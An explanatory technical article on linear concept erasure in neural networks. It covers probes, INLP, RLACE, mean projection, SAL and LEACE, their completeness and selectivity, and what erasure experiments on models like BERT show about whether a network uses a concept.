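# Linear concept erasure in neural networks, its completeness and selectivity, and what it shows about causal use

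## What erasing a concept from a network is meant to show

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the numbers inside a neural network so that a simple classifier can no longer recover a chosen property of the input from them. Researchers remove the property partway through the computation, let the network finish, and see whether the output changes. They infer that the network relied on the property if the output gets worse, and that it did not if the output stays the same. This experiment addresses a limitation of an older tool, the probe, which can find a property inside a network but cannot show that the network uses it.

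BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, has to choose between *locks* and *lock* in the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The right answer depends on the singular subject *boy*, not on the plural *keys* next to the blank. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, reports that BERT prefers the correct verb form in 98.62% of such sentences taken from Wikipedia. BERT must therefore use information about the subject's grammatical number, but it is much harder to tell whether it uses the number information that a researcher finds at a particular point inside the network.

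### Hidden states and probes

BERT splits a sentence into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or, here, the blank. It processes them in 12 layers. Each layer computes a list of 768 numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state* or *representation* at that layer. A final component uses the last hidden state at the blank to score every word in BERT's vocabulary as a candidate. A *concept*, written Z, is a labelled property of the input. In the example, Z is the grammatical number of the subject, either singular or plural.

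A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict the concept from hidden states. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "plural" if the total passes a threshold. Canby and colleagues used probes on BERT's last hidden state at the blank to predict the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy, and the number of the noun just before the blank (*keys* in the example) with 88.4% accuracy. The hidden state contains information about that noun's number even though it has no bearing on the correct verb form.

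### Readable and used

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes could detect a property that was useless for a network's task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every subject was singular, so subject number could not help. On fresh sentences, probes still distinguished singular subjects from plural ones with 76% to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. The pretrained word vectors with which the networks started partly explain this result. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 67% and 71%, still well above chance. In an artificial task on strings of letters, they scattered one irrelevant letter through the data at random, and a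 probe could still detect its presence.

These were small networks of a kind that language models have since replaced, but the gap also appears in recent language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked out the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that a model got wrong, 37 times the rate of chance, so the information was still present in the last layer.

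Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features used by a truthfulness probe also affected the answers of the model it was reading, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They identified the features the probe weighted most with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into thousands of separate features. Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also among the 100 to which the model's own True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, so most of the features the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's answer.

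*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were often readable in the model Qwen3 14B, but the directions found for them barely controlled its choice of words. The model may not use the relations, or the method may have found the wrong directions.

A probe can find a concept that the network does not use, for several reasons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech. A network cannot use information that its hidden states do not contain, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022)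 describes being extractable as necessary but not sufficient for use. The paper calls an encoding *spurious* if a probe can find it but the model ignores it, and *functional* if the model relies on it. Researchers have to intervene on the encoding to tell which kind it is.

### Directions, projections and averages

A hidden state h can be pictured as a point in space, with two coordinates instead of 768. A *direction* is an arrow w from the origin. The dot product w·h, found by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how far h lies along w. A linear probe computes this dot product using its weights as w, so every linear probe for a two-valued concept picks out one direction.

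*Projection* flattens that direction. It subtracts from h the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Let w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1). Then w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so the part of h along w is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves h′ = (1, −1). The probe's total for h′ is 1 − 1 = 0. The total is also 0 for every other hidden state edited this way, so the probe now gives the same answer for all of them. The difference between the two coordinates is 2 both before and after the edit, so the edit preserves whatever the network stored in that difference.

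Flattening one direction is often not enough, because a new probe trained on the flattened hidden states may detect the concept along another direction. An *eraser* is any function applied to hidden states to remove a concept. It may flatten a whole *subspace* at once, which is the set of all points reachable by combining several directions. The number of independent directions it removes is the *rank* of the edit.

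Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is 1 and 3 in two singular sentences, and 5 and 7 in two plural ones. The *means* are 2 and 6, and a probe can use the difference to predict number. *Covariance* measures how much two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their respective means. With singular labelled 0 and plural labelled 1, the covariance between coordinate and label is 1. Lowering both plural values by 4 makes the two means equal and the covariance 0. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an eraser of the same name, proves that a linear eraser only has to make every coordinate's covariance with the concept 0. No linear predictor of the concept can then do better than a constant guess, a condition called *linear guardedness*.

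### The test, step by step

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned erasure into a test of whether a network uses a property for a task. They reasoned that if it does, removing the property should make the network worse at the task. If removal has little or no effect on performance, the property is not a significant factor in how the network does the task.

1. Train a probe to predict the subject's number from BERT's hidden states at some layer. If no probe beats guessing, there is nothing to erase and the test stops.
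2. Fit an eraser for number and apply it to the hidden state.
3. Put the edited hidden state back and run the remaining layers as usual.
4. Over many sentences, compare how often BERT prefers the correct verb form with and without the edit.
5. If accuracy falls, conclude that BERT was using the number it held at that point. If accuracy stays put, conclude that it was not.

If the erasure succeeds, BERT can't use grammatical number to choose between *locks* and *lock*, so its accuracy should fall towards what it would get by always picking the more common form.

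The qualifier "at that point" in step 5 matters because the result depends on where the concept is erased. Lasri and colleagues ran this test on grammatical number in BERT and found that erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only up to the eighth layer, while erasing it at the blank lowered accuracy only after the ninth. Between those layers, the information moves from the noun to the blank. They also found that an eraser fitted on verbs didn't lower accuracy at the noun, and one fitted on nouns didn't lower it at the blank, because BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. A researcher who erased at the wrong layer or with the wrong eraser would have seen no drop in accuracy and might have concluded that BERT doesn't use grammatical number at all.

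### Completeness and selectivity

Step 5 follows from step 4 only if the edit was both complete and selective. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an edit removes the target concept. *Selectivity*, which some papers call surgicality, is how little it changes everything else. An incomplete edit and an unselective one lead to different false conclusions.

Suppose first that the eraser is incomplete. It removes one direction that encodes the subject's number, but later layers still read number from a second direction, or from a nonlinear pattern that no linear probe can detect. BERT therefore keeps answering *locks*, and the experimenter wrongly reports that BERT does not use the subject's number, even though the task cannot be done without it. Agreement is a good test case because we know beforehand that the model must use number. For most concepts we don't know whether the model uses them, and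 nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

The opposite failure can occur if the experimenter instead erases the grammatical number of *keys* to test whether the neighbouring noun influences BERT. In ordinary text, the neighbouring noun's number is correlated with the subject's, so an eraser fitted on such text can also remove part of the subject's number. Accuracy then falls because the edit damaged the information about *boy*, but the experimenter reports that BERT relies on the nearest noun. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the general point in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that after an unselective edit, nobody can tell whether a change in behaviour is due to the concept or to collateral damage.

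Incomplete erasure mainly undermines a finding of no effect, while poor selectivity mainly undermines a finding of harm. If a selective edit leaves some of the concept behind and accuracy still falls, the effect is real and probably larger than measured. If an edit removes too much and nothing changes, that is fairly good evidence that the network was not relying on what it lost. However, as Barez and colleagues note, a second copy of the information or another pathway may keep the behaviour going.

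Making an eraser more complete tends to make it less selective. At the extreme, setting all 768 numbers in a hidden state to zero removes the concept completely, along with everything else. An eraser that does nothing is perfectly selective, so every useful eraser lies somewhere in between, and Canby and colleagues found the trade-off in each method they tried. Elazar and colleagues doubted that a perfect edit must exist, since a network may store a property such as part of speech so entangled with others that no edit can remove it alone. There is also no example of a correctly erased hidden state to copy. Replacing *boy* with *boys* makes BERT produce a plural hidden state, but English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural.

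Here, "selectivity" describes an edit, as it does for Elazar and colleagues. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead defines the selectivity of a probe, which is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy when every word type has been given a random label that the probe can only memorise. One linear probe in the paper scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. High selectivity in this sense is reassuring about the probe, but it provides no evidence about whether an eraser built from that probe would leave other concepts alone.

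Erasure is also used outside the study of how networks work. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the standard erasers to strip gender from word vectors and to keep decisions such as hiring from depending on race, gender or age. Related work applied projections to privacy. Several erasure methods come from this research and were built to keep a classifier from using a concept, which is a different aim from finding out whether it did.

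Running the test on BERT, or judging a published test, starts with the choice of eraser, because erasers differ in how many directions they remove and in what other information they remove along with the concept. The experimenter then has to identify confounds, the other properties that the edit is likely to disturb, and score the edit for completeness and selectivity before looking at BERT's answers. The next step is to run the later layers, alongside control edits that show how much harm any removal of the same size would do. Whatever the outcome, the experimenter still has to check what the linear edit may have left behind for the nonlinear layers downstream, and limit the claim to the concept, layer and task tested.

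## Erasing by training probes repeatedly or adversarially: INLP and RLACE

*Null It Out*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction from the representations, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict the concept. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), introduced two years later, fixes the number of directions in advance and searches for the set whose removal most reduces the performance of the best possible linear probe.

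### The INLP algorithm

A linear probe for a two-valued concept has one weight vector w. The *null space* of w is the set of points h with w·h = 0. Removing the direction w projects every hidden state onto this null space. For a concept with k values, the probe has k weight vectors, and the projection removes every direction they span. INLP starts from labelled hidden states.

1. Train a linear probe to predict Z.
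2. Project every hidden state onto the probe's null space.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the projected hidden states.
4. If the new probe beats the majority guess (always predicting the most common value) on held-out data, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. Combine all the projections into one matrix P. The eraser replaces h with Ph.

The projected data have no component along the earlier directions, so each new weight vector is orthogonal to the previous ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for binary concepts, assuming a convex loss and weights initialized to zero. Multiplying many projections accumulates rounding error, so their implementation stores the directions and rebuilds P from them at each step.

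Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. In GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with a male association from words with a female one. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*, reduced its accuracy to 80.7%, while ten INLP steps reduced it to 54.4%.

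### INLP on four points

Four hidden states with two coordinates each are enough to show how INLP can go wrong.

| Hidden state (x₁, x₂) | Z | First probe, −x₁ + x₂ | After step one | x₁ + x₂ | After step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | −3 | (0, 0) |

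The first probe has weights (−1, 1) and classifies all four points correctly. Least squares and a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the widest gap between two classes, both give these weights. Flattening the data along (−1, 1) moves every point onto a diagonal line, where only x₁ + x₂ varies. Predicting Z = +1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2 still gets three of the four points right. This 75% accuracy is above the 50% expected from guessing, so one step does not completely erase Z.

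The only direction left for a second probe is (1, 1). Projecting it out sends all four points to the origin, which removes the concept along with all other information, so two steps are not selective.

A better edit would set x₂ to 0 and keep x₁, removing the concept completely while deleting only one direction. The coordinate x₁ takes the values 1 and −1 once in each class, so it carries no information about Z. LEACE, the closed-form eraser, also deletes only one direction.

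INLP misses this edit because it deletes the direction that best predicts Z, which differs from the direction that should be deleted. In these data x₂ = x₁ + Z, so a probe predicts Z best by subtracting x₁ from x₂, which gives it weights (−1, 1). But Z covaries only with x₂, so the covariance vector is c = (0, 1). Deleting (−1, 1) removes part of the harmless coordinate x₁ and leaves part of the link between x₂ and Z. In general, a least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, but a single orthogonal projection removes all the covariance with Z only if it maps c to zero.

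### Choosing the classifier, the penalty and the stopping point

INLP works with any linear classifier, and the choice affects which directions it removes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) analysed the linear SVM that Ravfogel and colleagues mainly used. When the classes are linearly separable, the SVM's direction depends only on points at the outer edge of each class. Two data sets with the same outline therefore give the same direction, even if most of the points inside are arranged differently. After the projection, the classes may still be largely separable in one of them. On GloVe vectors, INLP took 14 steps to reduce the accuracy of a two-way gender classifier to 50.5%, while a single projection along the difference between the class means reduced it to 50.6%.

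Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also changes the probe's direction. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the least-squares probe on the four points has direction (−1, 1 + λ). Without a penalty, the coordinate that remains after the first step still explains 20% of the variance in Z. With λ = 9, the direction is (−1, 10), close to the covariance vector, and this share falls below 1%. No finite penalty brings it to exactly zero. A strong penalty can also make a probe too weak to find what remains, so INLP may stop too early. Training a fresh probe with a weaker penalty on separate data would reveal this.

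Elazar and colleagues stopped INLP once the probe's accuracy on development data was within one percentage point of always guessing the majority class. Relying on accuracy alone can stop INLP too early. After the first step on the four points, the data are symmetric about the origin, so least squares and logistic regression both put the cut-off at x₁ + x₂ = 0 and get two of four right. The accuracy rule would stop there, although a cut-off at x₁ + x₂ = 2 gets three right. The probe's loss, or the covariance between the remaining coordinates and Z, would show that the concept is still readable.

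Small samples cause the opposite mistake. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated hidden states with 1,024 coordinates, only one of which determined the label. They used a sample to estimate which direction to remove, removed it and trained a fresh probe. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. The probe still scored 0.881 when the direction was estimated from 100 examples, and 0.572 when it was estimated from 8,000. Removing the true coordinate gave 0.499. A repeated eraser would keep deleting directions in such data only because its first estimate was slightly off.

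Some experimenters fix the number of steps in advance. *Null It Out* used 35 steps for GloVe and 300 for BERT, and its appendix calls the number in one experiment "somehow arbitrary". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) published the 300-step matrix for reuse in the method's code repository, *nullspace projection*. They fitted it to one token's last-layer hidden state in a set of biographies. Using it requires retraining the linear layer that follows, so it is poorly suited to testing an unmodified network.

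If INLP runs for too many steps, it keeps changing the representations after a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tracked how well similarities between GloVe vectors matched human ratings of word similarity as INLP removed gender. Over 35 steps, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between steps 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely predict gender any more. Keeping the first eight steps and removing random directions in the other 27 gave an average correlation of 0.486, so the later steps were behaving like random deletions, and most of the rise was not a benefit of removing gender.

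Inspecting the directions can also suggest that some may not capture the intended concept. In the biographies experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues listed the words nearest to each end of each direction. The first direction separated *his* and *he* from *herself* and *she*. The fifth had years such as 1935 and 1955 at one end and *yoga* at the other. The researchers could not tell whether directions like the fifth reflected subtle differences between the biographies of men and women or accidents of the data.

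### RLACE: choosing the projection against the best probe

INLP removes whatever its latest probe used. RLACE judges a projection by how well the best probe does afterwards. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, wrote this as a minimax game, an optimisation in which two sets of variables pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Phₙ)

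Here hₙ is the nth hidden state, zₙ is its label, θ is the probe's weights and ℓ is the probe's prediction loss. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it. The matrix P must be an orthogonal projection that removes k directions. This rank constraint protects selectivity, because without it P could set every hidden state to zero. The experimenter should choose the smallest k for which a newly trained probe does no better than guessing.

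With squared error as the loss, the game has an exact solution that removes only the direction of the covariance between the hidden states and the label. On the four points this direction is (0, 1), so the solution keeps x₁ and deletes x₂. Ravfogel and colleagues use the difference between this direction and the least-squares weights to prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

Classification losses have no such formula, and searching for P by small adjustments is difficult because the set of projections is not *convex*, meaning that it does not contain all the points between its members. The average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging the projection that deletes x₁ with the one that deletes x₂ gives an edit that halves both coordinates, which hides nothing, since a probe can double its weights on them.

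RLACE enlarges the set of projections to a convex set called the Fantope. Let R = I − P be the matrix that picks out the removed part of a hidden state. For a projection, k of R's eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales its own principal directions) equal 1 and the others equal 0. The relaxed version allows any values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, so it can remove a direction partially. The search then alternates between updating the probe and updating P.

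1. Hold P fixed and adjust θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and adjust P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Bring P back into the allowed set by shifting all of R's eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1, with the shift chosen so that they add up to k.
4. At intervals, freeze P, train a probe on its output until it stops improving, and record the loss. Keep the P with the highest recorded loss.
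5. At the end, turn the result into a true projection that removes the k directions with the largest eigenvalues in R.

The relaxation makes the search possible but does not guarantee the best answer. Logistic loss is convex in both θ and P, because the score θ·Ph is linear in each. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, but that would require the loss to be concave in P. In their runs the objective did not settle smoothly, so the periodic check in step 4 matters. Every run did at some point reach a projection that held a fully trained probe to majority accuracy. In a GloVe run with k = 6, six eigenvalues ended close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the final rounding changed little.

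On GloVe vectors, removing one direction with RLACE reduced gender classification accuracy to almost 50%, whereas INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. For BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the methods on hidden states from biographies, reduced to 300 coordinates, and retrained a classifier to predict the person's profession after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

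| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |

One INLP step barely affected gender, while a hundred steps lowered profession accuracy by 7 points. RLACE lowered it by less than 2 points even when it removed a hundred directions, so the number of directions does not by itself explain INLP's larger drop. RLACE's disadvantage is that its search takes a lot of computation and its result is uncertain. The GloVe experiment ran for 50,000 rounds, and the user must choose k, the learning rate and the interval between checks.

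### Why the number of steps is not the concept's dimension

The number of INLP steps is not a reliable measure of how many directions a network uses for a concept. *Null It Out* concluded from its long runs that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender in word vectors, but RLACE later removed all the linearly readable gender information from the same kind of vectors by removing one direction. The number of steps also varies between experiments, from the 14 that Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed on GloVe to more than 20 in the RLACE comparison.

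For concepts with many values, the reported number of removed directions can exceed the number actually removed. Elazar and colleagues listed 738 removed directions for 41 types of grammatical dependency in BERT, which is 18 steps multiplied by 41 labels. The same calculation gave 820 for a second set of hidden states, but BERT's hidden states have only 768 coordinates, so the product is only an upper limit on the rank of the edit. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the first experiment and needed 779 projections. For fine-grained parts of speech they needed 765, where the original had used 585.

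Researchers still treat such counts as numbers of dimensions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trains probes one after another on a video model, removes each probe's directions and counts the probes that succeed. Each probe for direction of motion predicts a sine and a cosine, so the paper counts K successful probes as 2K dimensions. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies a similar procedure to whether a video is physically plausible. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to near chance within two or three steps, which the paper interprets as two or three principal directions. It compares this with the 40 to 80 dimensions that the first paper reported for direction of motion.

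Jin and colleagues proved that this interpretation fails even with unlimited data. Let S and N be two independent, normally distributed numbers, and let the concept Z be the sign of S. The hidden state is

h = (S + aN, N)

where a is a constant that mixes N into the first coordinate. This mixing is a *shear*, an invertible change of coordinates. Subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S exactly, so every value of a preserves all the information. Removing one direction is also always enough to make the hidden state independent of Z, because an edit can replace h with (0, N). The four points are a small version of this construction with a = 1, the coordinates swapped, and S and N limited to 1 and −1.

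When a = 0, the probe points along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only N, so INLP stops after one step. When a ≠ 0, the least-squares probe points along (1, −a), but the covariance with Z still points along (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves some covariance behind, and a second step deletes the rest of the plane. INLP takes two steps instead of one, although the concept and the information are the same. A ridge penalty changes the probe's direction to (1 + λ, −a), but INLP still needs two steps for any finite λ.

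The amount left after the first step can be small. By Jin and colleagues' formula for the unpenalised probe, this amount peaks at about 13% of the variance in Z when a = 1 and approaches zero as a approaches zero. It may therefore be too small for a practical stopping rule to trigger a second step.

Their second theorem covers probes with several outputs, like those in the video study. S and N now contain r numbers each, the probe predicts all of S, and each step removes all the directions the probe uses. Without the shear, one step removes r directions, but with any shear, two steps remove all 2r directions in the space. For two outputs, the shear raises the removed rank from two to four, although removing two directions is enough to erase the concept in both cases.

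Jin and colleagues then tested finite samples with the video study's training settings. They drew random angles, used each angle's sine and cosine as S, and added two noise coordinates as N. They counted a probe as successful if it explained at least 10% of the variance on held-out data and its average error was at most 80 degrees. With 4,000 examples, exactly one probe succeeded in each of 20 runs, both with no shear and with a weak shear of 0.25. With each of the five shears they tried between 0.5 and 2, at least two probes succeeded in every run.

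At a = 1, an average of 5.75 probes succeeded within the experiment's limit of eight. Doubling that number, as the video study does, would give 11.5 dimensions in a space that has only four. This happens because successive probes in this procedure can revisit directions that earlier ones removed. Small samples also made the results less clear. With 500 examples, a second probe succeeded in 45% of the runs without shear.

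The count depends on coordinates because INLP's idea of a right angle does. A *metric* is a matrix G that defines lengths and angles, so that two weight vectors v and w count as perpendicular when v·Gw = 0. Removing the direction of w then becomes

h′ = h − (w·h / w·Gw) Gw

Ordinary INLP uses the identity matrix for G, which reduces this to the usual projection. Jin and colleagues prove that an invertible change of coordinates leaves the whole sequence of edits, including its length, unchanged if the metric changes with the coordinates. If a matrix A converts each hidden state h, written as a row, into hA, then G must become AᵀGA. The probes and any penalty must change to match, and the experimenter must fix G before the first edit.

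The covariance matrix of the unedited hidden states changes in this way, so using it as G keeps the count fixed. In a simulation with eight coordinates and a two-dimensional target, ordinary erasure took two steps in the unstretched coordinates and eight in each of the 200 stretched versions. With the covariance metric, it took two steps every time. Common corrections to an estimated covariance matrix, such as shrinking it towards the identity, generally break this guarantee. Any fixed metric that transforms in the same way when the coordinates change also gives a stable count, and two such metrics can give different counts, so the theorem does not establish covariance as the correct metric for a concept.

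The dependence also appears in a trained network. Jin and colleagues took features from the video model V-JEPA2 and removed ten directions that predicted whether a hand was touching an object. Fresh probes then scored an average AUROC of 0.665. When they first stretched the coordinates, up to ten times more in some directions than in others, fresh probes scored 0.776 after the same procedure. Stretching raised the score in all 25 comparisons, although it destroyed no information. In a related test, rotating the coordinates made no difference, as the theorem predicts when right angles are defined in the ordinary way.

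The number of steps therefore depends on the probe, penalty, metric, sample and stopping rule, and a published count means little without them. A causal experiment needs the rank of the final edit instead, computed directly from P, because the random-direction control has to remove the same number of independent directions.

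## Erasing in closed form: mean projection, SAL and LEACE

INLP and RLACE find the directions to remove by training probes, while other erasers compute the edit directly from averages over the labelled hidden states. Mean projection removes the direction between two class means, and spectral attribute removal (SAL) does the same for concepts with more values. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the same directions with an oblique projection, which changes the hidden states less. All three methods rely on a theorem that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

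### What linear guardedness means

Ravfogel and colleagues judged INLP by accuracy, so a concept counted as linearly guarded when no linear classifier could beat the majority guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) instead uses cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. It compares the best loss with and without access to the hidden state, and counts the concept as guarded if access lowers the loss by less than a small ε. *LEACE* defines hidden states as linearly guarding a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

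A linear predictor outputs b + Θh, where b is a constant and Θ is a matrix of weights. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of the two losses. Squared error, cross-entropy and the SVM's hinge loss are convex, but the error rate is not.

The paper proves that guardedness is equivalent to each of two conditions that are easier to check: every class has the same mean hidden state, and every coordinate of h has zero covariance with each of the concept's labels, Z₁ to Zₖ. Here k is the number of values the concept can take, and Zⱼ is 1 if the jth value applies and 0 otherwise.

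To see that equal means imply guardedness, take any linear predictor and any class. By convexity, the average loss within the class is at least the loss at the average prediction, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. By linearity, the average prediction is the prediction for the class mean. If μ_Z is the mean of the class with label Z, then

E[ℓ(b + Θh, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(b + Θμ_Z, Z)]

When all class means equal the overall mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant prediction b + Θμ. The predictor does no better than this constant, so it does no better than the best constant.

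Proving the other direction, that a guarded concept has zero covariance with every coordinate, requires only cross-entropy loss. For a two-valued concept, the best constant predictor gives Z = 1 probability p, the share of inputs with that label. At this predictor, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − Z)h], which equals −Cov(h, Z). If any coordinate covaries with Z, a small weight of the right sign on that coordinate lowers the loss below the constant predictor's, so the concept is not guarded. The paper extends this argument to any number of classes.

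The remaining step is to show that zero covariance and equal means are the same condition. If μⱼ is the mean hidden state of class j, then

Cov(h, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) (μⱼ − μ)

Every class has positive probability, so this covariance is zero exactly when μⱼ = μ. *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, gives another form, Cov(h, Zⱼ) = Var(Zⱼ) δⱼ, where δⱼ is the mean of the hidden states in class j minus the mean of all other hidden states. The covariance with a label therefore always points along a difference between means.

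The restriction to convex losses matters when an experimenter scores an edit by accuracy. Suppose a single coordinate takes the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 in four singular sentences, and 1, 1, 1 and −3 in four plural ones. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, and logistic regression fitted to these sentences gives each label a probability of 50%. A cut-off at 0 still classifies six of the eight sentences correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means also do not force the AUROC of every linear score to 0.5. Here, the raw coordinate has an AUROC of 0.56.

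### The condition on an eraser

An affine eraser replaces h with Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Let C be the cross-covariance matrix, whose jth column is Cov(h, Zⱼ). Adding a constant does not change a covariance, so

Cov(Ph + b, Z) = PC

The edited hidden states guard Z exactly when PC = 0, that is, when the null space of P contains every column of C.

This condition also limits how many directions an eraser needs to remove. The k label numbers sum to 1 for every input, so the columns of C sum to zero and span at most k − 1 directions. *LEACE* reports that its eraser removed 17 directions in an experiment on 18 parts of speech in BERT. Twenty steps of INLP removed up to 360, but a classifier could still beat the majority guess afterwards.

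The condition determines which directions P must send to zero, but it does not restrict b or how P acts on the rest of the space. Mean projection, SAL and LEACE differ in these choices.

### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection for two-valued concepts. Let w = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the two class means. The eraser flattens that direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

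The projection sends w to zero, so the two means coincide afterwards. For a concept with n values, the eraser has to remove the (n − 1)-dimensional subspace spanned by the differences between means. These differences are usually not at right angles, so the edit should remove the whole subspace at once. The formula above also shifts the overall mean of the hidden states. Subtracting μ before the projection and adding it back avoids the shift. Guardedness holds with or without this step.

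Outliers are the method's main weakness. A few extreme points can pull a class mean away from most of its class, as the values 3 and −3 did in the eight sentences above, and the projection may then leave the classes largely separable. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed projecting out the difference between the classes' Tukey medians instead. A Tukey median is a point chosen so that every flat cut through it leaves as many points as possible on each side. They proved that after this projection any linear classifier must misclassify at least n/(d + 1) points, where n is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of coordinates. For 7,500 words in each class and 300 coordinates, this guarantees only 25 errors. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in so many dimensions, so the experiments tested only mean projection.

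Those experiments repeated INLP's gender tests on GloVe vectors. With three classes (masculine, feminine and neutral words), mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.2%, where chance is 33.3%. INLP took 12 steps to reach 34.9%. The other measures compare mean projection with INLP on two classes.

| Measure | Mean projection | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small nonlinear gender classifier | 81.6% | 85.0% |
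| Nearest neighbours changed, random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Nearest neighbours changed, given names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings (0.373 before) | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| Stereotype scores on three word lists (0 is unbiased) | 0.173, 0.191, 0.110 | 0.008, 0.084, −0.310 |

Mean projection disturbed the neighbourhoods much less than INLP did. Among the given names, many of mean projection's changes replaced one name with another, whereas 46 of INLP's replacements were not normally spelled names.

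To check whether INLP's better scores came from removing more gender information, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. The similarity correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and the stereotype scores fell to roughly INLP's level on the first list and close to zero on the third. Random projections alone raised the correlation to 0.447 but did not reduce the stereotype scores. Removing gender once was therefore necessary to lower the stereotype scores, but random projections again explain most of INLP's further improvement.

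### SAL

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, used a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix to handle any number of labels. The decomposition gives a list of perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, u₁, u₂ and so on, together with a singular value for each. The first direction is the one along which the hidden states covary most strongly with some combination of the labels, and each later one is the strongest that remains. SAL collects the first k directions as the columns of a matrix U and removes them:

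h′ = h − UUᵀh

This formula assumes the hidden states have mean zero. Shao and colleagues choose k from the singular values, stopping once the next one is smaller than the first by a set factor. If k equals the rank of C, the removed directions span all its columns and the edit guarantees linear guardedness. A smaller k leaves some covariance behind. For a two-valued concept, C has rank one and full-rank SAL is the same as mean projection.

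On GloVe vectors, however, Shao and colleagues found that removing one direction left gender classification perfect, while removing two reduced accuracy to 50.2%. According to the theorem, one direction should have been enough. The second was probably needed because the hidden states and labels were not centred. Without centring, the first direction mostly captures the overall mean of the word vectors, and gender appears only in the second. Subtracting the means before computing C avoids this problem.

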